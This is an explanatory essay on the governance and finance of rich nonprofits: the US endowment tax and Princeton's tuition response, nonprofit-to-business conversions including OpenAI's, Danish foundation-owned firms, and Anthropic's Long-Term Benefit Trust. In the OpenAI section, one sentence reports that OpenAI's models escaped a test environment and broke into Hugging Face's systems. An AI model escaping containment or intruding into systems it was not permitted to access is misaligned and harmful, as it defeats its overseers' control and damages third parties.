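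It could also enroll 500 more students, which would bring its endowment down to $2 million per student and save about $50 million a year. That is about $100,000 for each additional student, more than Princeton's estimated full price of $90,718 for 2025–26. The university could therefore charge the new students nothing and still save money, if teaching and housing each one cost less than $100,000. But this works only near a threshold. Princeton, with $36.4 billion and 9,100 students at the time, would have had to double its enrollment.

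The 3,000-student test, however, discourages small, rich colleges from admitting more paying students. A rich college with 2,950 tuition-paying students would become taxable if it admitted another 50. Students with full scholarships from the college do not count toward the 3,000, but they do count when it calculates its endowment per student. A college that wants to grow without paying more tax therefore has a reason to make tuition free for the students it adds.

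Delaying sales also helps, because a university owes tax on a gain only when it sells the investment. If it puts off selling an investment with a $100 million gain, it can keep the $8 million tax invested. At a 7 percent return, waiting ten years leaves it about $7 million better off after all taxes. Delay does not lower the tax rate, because unsold investments still count at full market value. Universities subject to the original tax owe nothing on gains they had built up by the end of 2017.

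### Harvard's $1.9 billion liability

Harvard has begun to account for the 8 percent rate, which applies to it from fiscal 2027. Blonigen and Lee report that its tax liability rose from $317 million to $1.9 billion in its fiscal 2026 accounts. Most of this is an estimate of the tax Harvard will owe when it sells investments that have gained value. The tax will probably cost Harvard roughly $300 million a year, and those payments will include part of the $1.9 billion as it sells the investments.

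Harvard's taxes on investment income also rose in fiscal 2026, from $47.3 million to about $207 million, because it realized more gains. The rate was still 1.4 percent. Nearly $181 million of the total came from the endowment's income. If all of that was tax at 1.4 percent, the endowment had about $12.9 billion of taxable income, more than three times the $3.75 billion that would produce a $300 million bill at 8 percent. Harvard had a reason to sell before the rate rose, since the tax on a $1 billion gain would increase from $14 million to $80 million. The accounts do not show whether it timed its sales for this reason.

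The Tax Policy Center suggested that a small fall in Harvard's endowment per student could move the university into the 4 percent bracket and halve its tax. That has become less likely because the endowment grew by about a fifth in fiscal 2026.

### How Princeton escaped the tax

In August 2025, a month after the law passed, Princeton made tuition free for most undergraduates from families with incomes up to $250,000. Connell reports that this raised its financial aid spending from $283 million to $327 million a year. Nearly half of its 5,700 undergraduates had already received enough aid to cover tuition, and 88 percent of its 3,280 graduate students were fully funded PhD students. That left roughly 3,300 students who might have been paying tuition, so Princeton needed to make it free for only a few hundred more to bring the number below 3,000.

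In January 2026 a Princeton investment official said at a private event that the university would owe no endowment tax, according to a student newspaper report quoted in the UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026). Estimates of the tax it would otherwise have paid range from about $180 million to $223 million a year, at least four times the cost of the extra aid. Princeton had declined to say how the tax affected its plans. It had also expanded aid in 2022, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Princeton Expands Financial Aid Across Income Spectrum*, so it might have offered some of the new aid anyway.

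A student who pays any tuition counts toward the 3,000, so cutting a family's tuition from $5,000 to nothing lowers the count, but cutting it from $40,000 to $10,000 does not. Giving more help to poor students who already pay no tuition does not lower it either. A university trying to get below 3,000 therefore has most reason to help families with fairly high incomes.

The Treasury must write rules to stop universities from avoiding the tax, including by restructuring their endowment funds. Waiving tuition does not resemble the statute's examples of avoidance, and the Bar Association has urged the Treasury to limit its rules to specific abuses. Princeton's approach of waiving tuition will probably survive unless Congress changes the test.

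Princeton kept cutting its budget after it escaped the tax. In February, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Princeton had asked departments to cut 5 to 7 percent over the past year, and listed the tax among the reasons. Princeton University (2026) then announced a 5.4 percent increase in undergraduate aid for 2026–27, to $342 million, while planning further savings because of lower expected investment returns and federal research cuts. In October, The Daily Princetonian's *Princeton endowment at all time high following 24 percent investment increase* (2026) put the endowment at $42.3 billion.

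### Other universities' responses

Other rich universities have also expanded free tuition. The EDU Ledger's *As Elite Colleges Race to Offer Free Tuition, Benefits Remain Concentrated* (2026) attributes the trend to competition, public pressure over prices and the endowment tax. The tax is the least convincing explanation for large universities, because they would still have far more than 3,000 paying students after a generous expansion of aid.

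The University of Pennsylvania, which is also subject to the tax, asked its schools and centers to cut certain expenses by 4 percent in 2026, on top of 5 percent the year before. Its officials said finances looked better than they had expected. There is little sign so far that taxed universities have raised their payout rates or enrolled many more students because of the law, though the higher tax rates have applied for less than a year.

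### Whether the tax helps students or costs them

James Murphy and Ryan Cieslikowski, who campaign for wider access to elite colleges, argue that Princeton's response shows what a tax can achieve. In a *New York Times* article excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times* (2026), they call for a tax on every college with more than $500,000 per student, regardless of enrollment. The rate would fall, possibly to zero, as a college enrolled more students from the bottom 80 percent of incomes and gave them enough aid to avoid debt. Unlike the present tax, their proposed tax would give Harvard as well as Princeton a reason to change whom it admits.

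Universities reply that the tax takes money from the students it is supposed to help. In a letter to Congress, university leaders warned that the original tax would "constrain the resources available" to the institutions that do most to reduce costs for low- and middle-income students (Princeton University, 2018). The Tax Policy Center agrees that the tax is more likely to reduce spending on education than to increase it.

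For most taxed universities, that argument is stronger. Harvard cannot lower its bill by offering more scholarships, and $300 million is almost 12 percent of what its endowment paid out in fiscal 2026. Trustees could spare students some of the cost by letting the endowment grow more slowly. But Brown and colleagues found that universities tended to cut payouts after investment losses, and trustees may respond to a tax the same way.

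A payout requirement would have served Congress's stated purpose better than the new tax. If Harvard had had to pay out 5 percent of its endowment's opening value in fiscal 2026, it would have withdrawn more than $200 million more. That is somewhat less than the tax will probably cost it each year, but Harvard would have spent the money on its own work instead of sending it to the Treasury. Congress would still have needed a further condition to ensure the money reached students.

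### The 2026 proposal on race and tax exemption

In September 2026 the Treasury and the IRS proposed a rule under which private universities could lose their whole tax exemption over policies unrelated to saving. The rule would deny exemption to any private school that discriminates by race, color, or national or ethnic origin, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Proposed Section 1.501(c)(3)-2*. Private schools already have to certify each year that they do not discriminate, according to the accounting firm RSM. PBS News' *Trump administration pushes to remove tax exemption for private colleges* (2026) reports that the rule would also cover programs meant to help students because of their race, including in admissions, scholarships and facilities.

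The rating agency Moody's warned that universities that lost their tax exemption could lose gifts and pay more to borrow (Unglesbee, 2026, *IRS tax plan could imperil college finances, Moody’s says*). By November, House Democrats, state attorneys general and law firms were asking the government to withdraw or narrow the rule (Shaw, 2026, *Officials, law firms, oppose proposed private school exemption rules*).

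The size of a university's endowment makes no difference under the proposal. A university with $4 million per student could keep its exemption and save every dollar it earned, while a small college with no savings could lose its exemption over a scholarship. The threat of losing gifts and cheap loans may even encourage universities to build reserves.

In July 2026 a group of Democratic Connecticut legislators with Yale degrees also threatened the university's tax-exempt status, in this case if it settled with the Trump administration over investigations of its admissions, according to Accounting Today's *Democrats threaten Yale with tax if school makes deal with Trump* (2026). Yale could therefore face a threat to its exemption whether it resisted the administration or settled, and neither choice would require it to spend more of its endowment.

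## When a nonprofit becomes a business

A nonprofit's board can also turn the organization into a for-profit company. The company can pay dividends and give its managers shares, which the non-distribution constraint had ruled out. But the nonprofit may have spent decades building its wealth with the help of gifts and tax exemptions, and no shareholder owns that wealth. Before the conversion, somebody has to value it and decide who gets the money.

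US law generally requires charitable assets to stay in charitable use. A charity can become a business, but its full value has to go to another charity, usually one with a similar purpose. The recipient is often a new grantmaker, known as a conversion foundation.

### How a conversion works

| Step | What somebody must decide | How insiders can gain |
|---|---|---|
| The board votes to convert | Whether a company would serve the mission better | Executives who recommend the plan may expect shares, bonuses or higher pay |
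| Advisers value the nonprofit | What it is worth | A low price leaves more for the new owners, who may include managers |
| A regulator reviews the terms | Whether the price and process are fair | The regulator relies heavily on figures from the nonprofit |
| The value goes to a charity | Which charity, and whether it gets cash or shares | Insiders may choose or join the charity's board |

When an ordinary company is sold, its shareholders receive the price, so they have a reason to hold out for more. When a nonprofit converts to a business, nobody on the selling side gains personally from a higher price. Suppose a nonprofit insurer is worth $500 million, and its managers and some investors buy it for $200 million. A foundation gets the $200 million, and the buyers gain the other $300 million. If the managers own a tenth of the new company, their share of that gain is $30 million.

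A charity that takes shares instead of cash depends less on the valuation. If the foundation received every share in the insurer, it would have the full $500 million whatever the appraiser thought. The valuation matters again once managers or outside investors get some of the shares.

### Health insurers

Many U.S. health plans began as nonprofits, and some became for-profit companies in the 1980s and 1990s to raise money from investors. FHP, a California health plan, was an early case. When it converted in 1985, a group that included insiders bought it for a little under $40 million, which went to a foundation. In 1997 a rival bought FHP for about $2 billion. The difference between the two prices overstates how cheap the first sale was, because FHP had grown a great deal in between, partly by buying another health plan for about $1 billion. But a foundation that had taken shares would have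 benefited from some of that growth.

In 1993 Blue Cross of California moved most of its business into a new for-profit company, WellPoint, and sold about a fifth of the shares to the public. To avoid paying for a conversion, it argued that it was still a nonprofit and owed charity nothing. Under pressure from regulators and consumer groups, it offered $100 million, and by 1996 it had agreed to a settlement worth about $3 billion. The settlement created two foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation. The HealthCare Foundation received a large block of WellPoint shares, sold them over several years and passed most of the proceeds to the Endowment.

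The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) notes that the California conversion foundations were governed separately from the companies that produced their wealth. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told the magazine that the disputes over those conversions established that the assets belonged to the public and needed independent governance to protect them.

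WellPoint later tried to buy CareFirst, the nonprofit Blue Cross insurer for Maryland, Delaware and the Washington area. In 2001 the two agreed on a price of $1.3 billion. The original terms gave CareFirst's executives large bonuses and severance payments, including more than $30 million for the chief executive. They would receive this money only if a sale went through, while any increase in the price would have gone entirely to charity. In March 2003 Maryland's insurance commissioner, Steven Larsen, rejected the deal as contrary to the public interest. He said the board had neglected CareFirst's nonprofit mission and failed to secure a fair price.

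Maryland's decision kept insiders from taking the money but left it with CareFirst, which had no general duty to spend it. The District of Columbia later passed a law that let its insurance commissioner decide whether CareFirst's Washington affiliate had saved too much, a power few American regulators have over a nonprofit. In 2014 the commissioner found an excess of about $56 million.

A fair price does not guarantee that the money will go to an independent foundation. When Empire Blue Cross converted in New York in 2002, the legislature directed 95 percent of its value to the state, which used much of it to raise health workers' pay.

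### OpenAI from 2015 to 2025

OpenAI's conversion, the largest so far, did not follow the insurers' model. OpenAI's founders set it up in Delaware in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary, capped investors' profits, and would receive anything above the caps.

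OpenAI's nonprofit board used its control in November 2023 to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. OpenAI then began to look for a structure with less nonprofit control. In December 2024 it proposed that a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, run the business. The nonprofit would have become a separate charity for health, education and science. In effect, the nonprofit would have given up control in return for money, as the insurers had.

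Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had started a review that October, and Rob Bonta, her counterpart in California, also objected to the loss of nonprofit control. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) dismissed the petition as a set of "serious misconceptions", but by then the company had announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object to a revised plan. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the new company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27 percent, worth about $135 billion, according to Fortune (2025).

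### Whether the price was fair

The foundation also received a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if the shares' value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, or about 17 percent a year. In return, it gave up its claim to all profits above the caps. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups, puts the nonprofit's earlier equity at about 2 percent, based on press reports from 2023.

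A simplified calculation shows why the two packages are hard to compare. Let *V* be the total value that OpenAI eventually produces for everyone with a claim on it, and *C* the level at which every investor has reached the cap. Once *V* passes *C*, the nonprofit's two claims are worth:

old claim = 0.02*C* + (*V* − *C*)

new claim = 0.26*V*

They are equal when *V* is about 1.32 times *C*. OpenAI has not disclosed the caps in place at the time of the restructuring, so the table assumes that *C* is $2 trillion. The table leaves out the warrant and any later dilution.

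| Eventual value | Old claim | New claim |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $40 billion | $520 billion |
| $3 trillion | $1,040 billion | $780 billion |
| $10 trillion | $8,040 billion | $2,600 billion |

The nonprofit therefore did very well out of the exchange unless OpenAI becomes enormously valuable. In that case, the nonprofit may have given up trillions of dollars, though the warrant would return some of that. Not For Private Gain describes the deal as a loss for the public unless, under the forecasts that OpenAI showed investors, the shares and warrant are worth about as much as the old claim.

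OpenAI replies that the shares and warrant position the foundation to be "the single largest long-term beneficiary" of its success. Microsoft's stake was slightly larger, so this depends on the warrant. It also compares the foundation's position with that of other shareholders instead of with what the foundation was entitled to before. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, adds that the foundation will have more to give away as the company grows.

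The attorneys general had better information than the public. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Jennings hired an independent financial adviser, Moelis, to analyze the deal. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), Bonta accepted that the terms were financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit and, on that basis, agreed not to object. But he relied on information from OpenAI and its advisers, and the agreement includes no valuation of what the nonprofit gave up. Outsiders can confirm that the nonprofit received a 26 percent stake, but they can't tell whether it should have been larger or smaller.

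### What the foundation controls

The foundation controls the company through a special class of stock, called Class N, rather than through its 26 percent stake. As long as the foundation holds this stock, only its board can appoint the company's directors, and the company needs its approval to change the mission or sell major assets. The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to reduce these rights.

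The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also stop the company from releasing an AI model. The company's directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions, but they may weigh profit against it on other questions, so the foundation has less control over the business than before.

Other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share carries one vote, they would need about 90 percent of the votes the foundation does not hold, or 77 percent if the foundation sold half its shares. The foundation could therefore sell a good deal of stock to pay for grants and still be fairly well protected.

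The main weakness is that the foundation and the company share most of their directors. When the deal closed, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, was the only director who sat on the foundation's board but not the company's. The agreements required a second such director within a year. Not For Private Gain (2026) reported in September, about a month before the deadline, that OpenAI had not yet named one and had added two directors to both boards. A shared director who thinks the company is taking too much risk would have to oppose, on the foundation's board, a plan they had supported on the company's. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen calls the foundation's control "illusory" because he sees no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)).

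Kolter's court testimony is some evidence against that. He said the committee had formally asked for delays to two models and had held up others by requesting more information. But in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had known about earlier warning signs, and found no evidence that the committee had its own staff.

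Critics' demands partly conflict. Bell wants the foundation to be independent of the company, and the coalition of nonprofits that monitors OpenAI wants it to diversify its investments, but Not For Private Gain focuses mainly on the foundation's power over the company's safety decisions. If the foundation sold all its stock and cut its ties to the company, as the California insurers' foundations did, it would lose that power. A foundation with a separate board that kept the Class N stock would give both sides most of what they want, and it could still sell ordinary shares to diversify.

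### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued in 2024 over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, and later sought $134 billion in damages. In May 2026 an advisory jury in Oakland took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had waited too long to sue, according to Michigan Public (2026). The judge agreed and dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (Fortune (2026)). Musk had three years to bring the first claim and two to bring the second. The Free Press Journal (2026) reports that he announced an appeal.

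As in the largest lawsuit over Latter-day Saint tithing, the donor lost for missing a deadline, and the court did not decide whether anyone had misused the charity's assets. The attorneys general can still act. California reserved all its rights in the agreement. It can also hire experts at the foundation's expense to review major changes, which partly makes up for the usual shortage of staff.

### A public charity with $167 billion

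Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity, so the 5 percent payout rule for private foundations does not apply to it. Some commentators suggested that it had become a private foundation after the restructuring, but the tax scholar Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* why it still qualifies as a public charity. The usual tests depend on the sources of a charity's income, not the size of its assets, and they ignore investment gains. A charity can therefore hold a fortune in shares and still need only fairly modest gifts to count as publicly supported. Large dividends, however, would count as investment income and could make the tests harder to pass.

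OpenAI's foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with $140.2 billion in shares and rights to another $26.8 billion, which made it the largest charity in the country by assets. These figures come from a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). By September 2026, Not For Private Gain put the foundation's stake at close to $200 billion.

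The foundation granted about $41 million in 2025, up from $7.6 million in 2024. The 2025 total was almost three times what the foundation had on hand at the start of the year, but only 0.02 percent of what it held at the end. Most of the money went to more than 200 nonprofits in a single round in December. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, called that round "an embarrassingly small amount of money".

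Giving has since increased. In March 2026 the foundation said it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the eight months to early December and paid out hundreds of millions of dollars. The $1 billion is about 0.6 percent of its assets at the start of the year. If the foundation were a private foundation with investments that averaged $167 billion, it would have to distribute roughly $8.2 billion a year, though it would have an extra year to pay each year's amount.

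The foundation has some excuse for starting slowly. It made its first full-time hires only in March, and almost all its wealth is in OpenAI shares, which do not yet trade on a stock market. OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner, which would make the shares much easier to sell. The foundation has also pledged $25 billion to cure diseases and make society more resilient to AI, but it set no date for spending the money when it announced the pledge.

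## Companies owned by foundations

The OpenAI Foundation is unusual in the United States, but in northern Europe foundations have controlled large businesses for more than a century. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) describes the typical case, in which a founder nearing the end of life irrevocably gives a new foundation a controlling stake in the company. The founder chooses the foundation's first board, which normally elects its own successors. The directors receive a fixed fee and seldom if ever own shares in the company, and no shareholder or bidder can remove them.

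Foundations controlled a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies when Hansmann and Thomsen wrote. The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled the brewer Carlsberg since 1882, and the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the foundation's board.

Danish law does not require these foundations to give anything to charity. Most of their charters provide for donations, but the company's needs usually come first. Under its charter, for example, the Hempel Foundation's main purpose is to continue and develop the Hempel companies. It supports culture, science and other causes out of profits "in so far as this purpose is fulfilled". The directors decide how much is left for donations, so they can keep profits in the business for decades. They are as free to accumulate as the trustees of a university, but the company they control has to compete to sell its products.

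### Novo Nordisk and Bosch

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, through Novo Holdings, an investment company it wholly owns. Novo Holdings reports that it holds 28.1 percent of Novo Nordisk's shares and 77.3 percent of the votes. It owns all of the unlisted A shares, each of which carries ten times as many votes as one of the B shares that the public can buy.

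Novo Holdings gets the same dividend per share as other shareholders, so Novo Nordisk must pay out about 3.56 kroner in total for Novo Holdings to receive 1 krone. Novo Holdings bears only 28 percent of the cost if managers waste money, although it could stop them on its own.

Bosch, the German engineering group, separates votes from dividends almost completely. A charity, the Robert Bosch Stiftung, owns about 94 percent of the capital but has no votes. The Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, whose members include senior Bosch managers and outside businesspeople, has about 93 percent of the votes and almost no capital. The founder's family holds most of the remaining capital and votes.

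Bosch's charity receives nearly all the dividends but cannot demand larger ones, while the people who vote cannot pay themselves the profits they retain. Bosch is closer to an ownerless organization than Novo Nordisk is, because the Novo Nordisk Foundation has both control and a claim to some of the profits. But that foundation itself has no owner who could collect the money.

### Profits, debt and management

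Several studies found that foundation-owned companies in Denmark were about as profitable as others, although under the usual theory of agency problems a company whose directors answer to nobody should do badly. Hansmann and Thomsen report that between 1982 and 2008 the foundation-owned companies' average return on equity, meaning profit as a share of shareholders' capital, was similar to that of family-owned companies and companies with many small shareholders. The foundation-owned companies' profits also fluctuated less.

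These averages may overstate how well foundation-owned companies perform. Foreign buyers often acquire Denmark's most profitable listed companies, which then drop out of the comparison, while foundations generally refuse to sell. A foundation that won't give up control also finds it harder to raise capital, so its company may take on only its most profitable projects, which raises the average return but leaves other worthwhile projects undone. The good results also come from the larger companies, and smaller foundation-owned ones tend to do worse than their rivals.

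*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned firms with about 50,000 other Danish firms from 2003 to 2012. The foundation-owned firms had an average of 817 employees, compared with 38 at the other firms, so the researchers adjusted for size, industry and profitability. The table shows how foundation-owned firms differed from three comparison groups. The last row is the sum of two of the study's estimates.

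| Difference at foundation-owned firms | From all other firms | From others with at least 100 employees | From family firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity as a share of assets | +10.7 points | +8.0 points | +6.4 points |
| Executives leaving per 100 firms a year, if the firm had no loss the year before | −7.0 | −7.7 | −2.7 |
| Executives leaving per 100 firms a year, if it had a loss | +1.6 | −2.2 | +7.4 |

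The foundation-owned companies had more equity and less debt, so they were better able to survive a bad year. Part of that equity was profit they had never paid out. Thomsen and colleagues attribute the foundations' patience partly to the lack of residual claimants (people entitled to the leftover profits) who could demand dividends.

Foundation-owned firms normally kept their executives longer than other firms, but this difference disappeared after a loss. A loss was followed by about 11 more departures per 100 foundation-owned firms, compared with fewer than 3 more per 100 other firms. Family firms, where the manager may be a relative of the owner, responded least. The data do not distinguish resignations from firings, and the larger response at foundation-owned firms was not statistically significant among firms with at least 100 employees. Still, the pattern suggests that the boards of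 foundation-owned firms do not protect managers regardless of results.

The study also estimated that 30 percent of foundation-owned firms survived past the age of 40, against 10 percent of other firms. Much of this gap could be due to selection, because founders usually give away a company that already exists, which excludes firms that failed early. If 20 of every 100 ordinary firms reach the age of 25 and 10 reach 40, then half of a random selection of 25-year-old firms would reach 40 even if foundation ownership did nothing to help them. In any one year, foundation-owned firms were not significantly less likely than family firms to close or be absorbed.

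Foundations helped pay for some of this research. *Corrigendum* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) reports that the original article left out support from a project funded by Copenhagen Business School and nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's. That is no reason to reject the results, which come from company accounts, but it would help if researchers without such ties repeated them.

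Staff may also get some of what shareholders would otherwise claim. *Foundation owned firms* (Draheim and Franke, 2017) found that German foundation-owned firms used more labor than similar firms. They may keep workers they don't need, or they may be slower to lay off workers they will need again.

### Whether founders gave away their best companies

Founders who want a lasting legacy are unlikely to leave a failing business to a foundation. If the companies they gave away were unusually good, ordinary profits afterward could mean the foundations ran them badly.

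Hansmann and Thomsen accept that foundation-owned companies were probably better than average at the start, but doubt that this explains the companies' results now. Half of the companies in their sample had belonged to a foundation for more than fifty years, and a good brand or a talented manager is unlikely to make up for bad ownership for that long.

This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because a company that has lasted fifty years under any owner has already outlived most of its rivals, and the sample excludes foundations whose companies went bankrupt early. Taxes may also have strengthened the selection. Until 1987, Danish founders who gave shares to a foundation avoided inheritance, wealth and capital gains taxes on the gift, and this exemption was worth most to founders with the most valuable companies. Researchers could use the end of the exemption to test whether foundation ownership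 improves performance, by comparing companies whose founders retired shortly before 1987 with those whose founders retired shortly after. Without such a test, the Danish evidence shows that foundation-owned companies can perform well over a long period, but not that foundation ownership is the cause.

### Distance between foundation and company

Comparing foundations with one another avoids part of this problem, because every company in the comparison had a founder who chose foundation ownership. Hansmann and Thomsen compared 110 Danish companies this way. They scored each foundation on how far its structure separated its board from the company's managers and focused the board on the company's results. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, another version of the research, they called this separation "managerial distance". The score included whether some of the company's shares traded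 on a stock exchange, which gives the board a share price to look at.

Companies performed better when their foundations kept more distance from the managers. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that distance turns a foundation's directors into "virtual owners", who see the company much as an outside investor would. One possible reason is that managers find it harder to win over a board that meets apart from them. Another is that the board's members identify more with the founder, whose wishes they have agreed to carry out. Hansmann and Thomsen find the second explanation more promising, but they cannot separate the two with their data.

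Success could also create distance, since a thriving company is more likely to list its shares or need a separate holding company. Hansmann and Thomsen think the differences between foundations mostly arose for unrelated reasons, such as what a founder happened to write in the charter decades ago. Money is unlikely to motivate the foundations' directors. At foundations that control listed companies, they earn about a third as much as the directors of listed companies. Their average age is 64, so few of them are probably trying to impress a future employer.

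### The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaces a board

A foundation has no owners, but it can still press for change at a company it controls, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation did in 2025. Novo Nordisk was losing ground to its rival Eli Lilly, and its share price had fallen by more than half since mid-2024. A new chief executive, Mike Doustdar, took over in August. The board and the foundation then disagreed about how many directors to replace. According to the board's statement, reprinted by Pharmaceutical Executive (2025), the board wanted to add a few people with new skills, while the foundation wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration". Because the foundation controlled most of the votes, the board called a shareholders' meeting for November 14.

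Seven directors, including the chair and vice chair, stepped down at the meeting, according to Novo Nordisk (2025). Kasim Kutay, the chief executive of Novo Holdings, was the only director elected by shareholders who stayed. Four directors elected by employees also remained. Lars Rebien Sørensen became chair. He had run the company from 2000 to 2016 and chaired the foundation, according to Deccan Herald's *Who's on Novo Nordisk's board after major shakeup*.

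Norway's sovereign wealth fund abstained and the California teachers' pension fund voted against Novo Nordisk's new directors, according to Particle.news' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as Chair After Shareholder Vote*. The Novo Nordisk Foundation had 77.3 percent of the votes, so it would have won even if every other shareholder had opposed it.

The first results after the change were poor. Novo Nordisk (2026) reported that sales rose 6 percent to 309.1 billion kroner in 2025 while operating profit fell 1 percent, and it expected adjusted sales to fall 5 to 13 percent in 2026 at constant exchange rates. BioSpace's *Novo Holdings assets fell 34% in 2025 as its namesake drugmaker struggled* reports that early in 2026 Novo Nordisk's market value reached its lowest level since before US regulators approved Wegovy in June 2021. These figures are a weak test of the new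 directors, who took office six weeks before the end of 2025 and inherited the company's prices, products and competitors.

The episode does show that a foundation can remove a board quickly once it decides to, even with no owner to push it. The foundation had good reason to act, because its wealth and its grants depend on the company. In 2025, Novo Holdings received 15 billion kroner in dividends from the companies it controls, but nothing from share buybacks, which Novo Nordisk had suspended (Novo Holdings, 2026).

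Nobody could discipline the foundation in the same way. Sørensen had chaired Novo Holdings since 2018, so he had helped to oversee the company while it built and then lost its lead in weight-loss drugs. He answered for this to a foundation board that he chaired. By taking over the company's board too, he removed much of the distance that Hansmann and Thomsen found valuable. He seems to have seen the problem, as he gave up the chair of Novo Holdings. BioSpace's *Novo Foundation Replaces Pharma’s Board, Revealing Deep Divisions Over Leadership* reports that he planned to stay on the company's board for only two to three years and told investors that this was not the governance "that we want for the future".

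### Danish supervision and the American limit

A Danish regulator checks whether these foundations obey the law and their charters, not whether they run their companies well. Hansmann and Thomsen wrote in 2018 that the regulator could replace a foundation's directors only for gross violations, and that low profits did not count. They knew of only one recent case, which involved a foundation set up to evade creditors. The regulator can also reduce directors' fees, though it rarely does. Foundations must file audited accounts that disclose any dealings with their own directors, which may help explain why few cases of self-dealing have come to light.

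The United States prevents most foundations from controlling companies. Since 1969 a private foundation and its insiders together have generally been able to own no more than 20 percent of a company's voting shares, or 35 percent if unrelated people control the company. A foundation that breaks this limit on "excess business holdings" owes a tax of 10 percent of the value of the excess, and 200 percent if it still does not sell the excess. In 2018 Congress made an exception for foundations that own all of a company's voting shares, receive all its profits and let independent managers run it, as the Newman's Own Foundation does with its food company. The Novo Nordisk Foundation would not qualify, since other investors own most of Novo Nordisk.

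The limit does not apply to public charities, so the OpenAI Foundation can control OpenAI, and nonprofit hospital groups can own insurers. The trust that supports the Milton Hershey School still controls the Hershey chocolate company. In 2002 Hershey's share price jumped when the trustees considered selling, and Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop them. The legal scholars Robert Sitkoff and Jonathan Klick took the price movements as evidence that the trust's control was costly. Hansmann and Thomsen reply that Hershey's shares did much better than its industry's over the four years around that episode.

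The Danish studies measure how much the companies earned, not how much the foundations gave away, so they do not show whether Congress was right to worry that charities would get little from a foundation that holds on to a business.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The AI company Anthropic has borrowed part of this model. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed in October to sell shares to the public. The stock has no claim on profits. The trustees choose their own successors in consultation with Anthropic and may not directly hold company stock. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists four trustees and one empty seat and notes that the trust's stock has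 no expiration date.

Anthropic's trust is more like the body that votes at Bosch than the Novo Nordisk Foundation, because it has power over the company but no stake in it. But most of the profits that reach Bosch's shareholders go to a charity, while Anthropic's would go to investors, who have an ordinary claim on the surplus but little power.

Anthropic's seven founders have their own company, which holds a single share carrying 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. By Lichtenberg's figures, the founders also own roughly a tenth of Anthropic, though they have pledged to give away 80 percent of that. Anthropic would come close to having no owner only if the special share disappeared, which happens once the number of founders in their company has stayed below three for 90 days.

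Outsiders have had trouble judging how secure the trust's power is. Shortly before the filing, loops (2026) complained in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust's governing agreement was not public. After reading the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees could together overrule the trust. He also expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left. The trust does not manage the company or set its strategy, so it can enforce its views mainly by replacing directors, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation did.

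Danish experience suggests that directors with no shares and modest pay, as in this design, can still oversee a large company. But a Danish foundation's board is supposed to keep its company prosperous, which can be measured from the accounts. No single number measures how well Anthropic's trustees do their job of helping the company balance profit against the responsible development of AI. Competition could also work against the trustees, because an AI company might gain customers by taking risks that they should oppose, whereas a brewer that ignores its foundation's main purpose loses money.

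### Which checks do the work

Competition for customers has the best evidence of any possible check on foundation-owned companies. It produces losses that a board can't easily explain away, and executive departures after losses suggest that foundations respond. Hansmann and Thomsen note that these companies sell more abroad than other Danish companies do, so they can't rely on a sheltered home market.

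The charter probably also helps explain these companies' low debt and stable management, because it gives directors one company to look after and a founder's wishes to respect. Competition explains these traits less well, since rivals in the same markets carry more debt. Outside shareholders are useful mainly for the share price they produce. They could not have overruled the Novo Nordisk Foundation, and Bosch has lasted without a stock market listing. The Danish regulator deters theft and enforces charters but does not intervene in business decisions.

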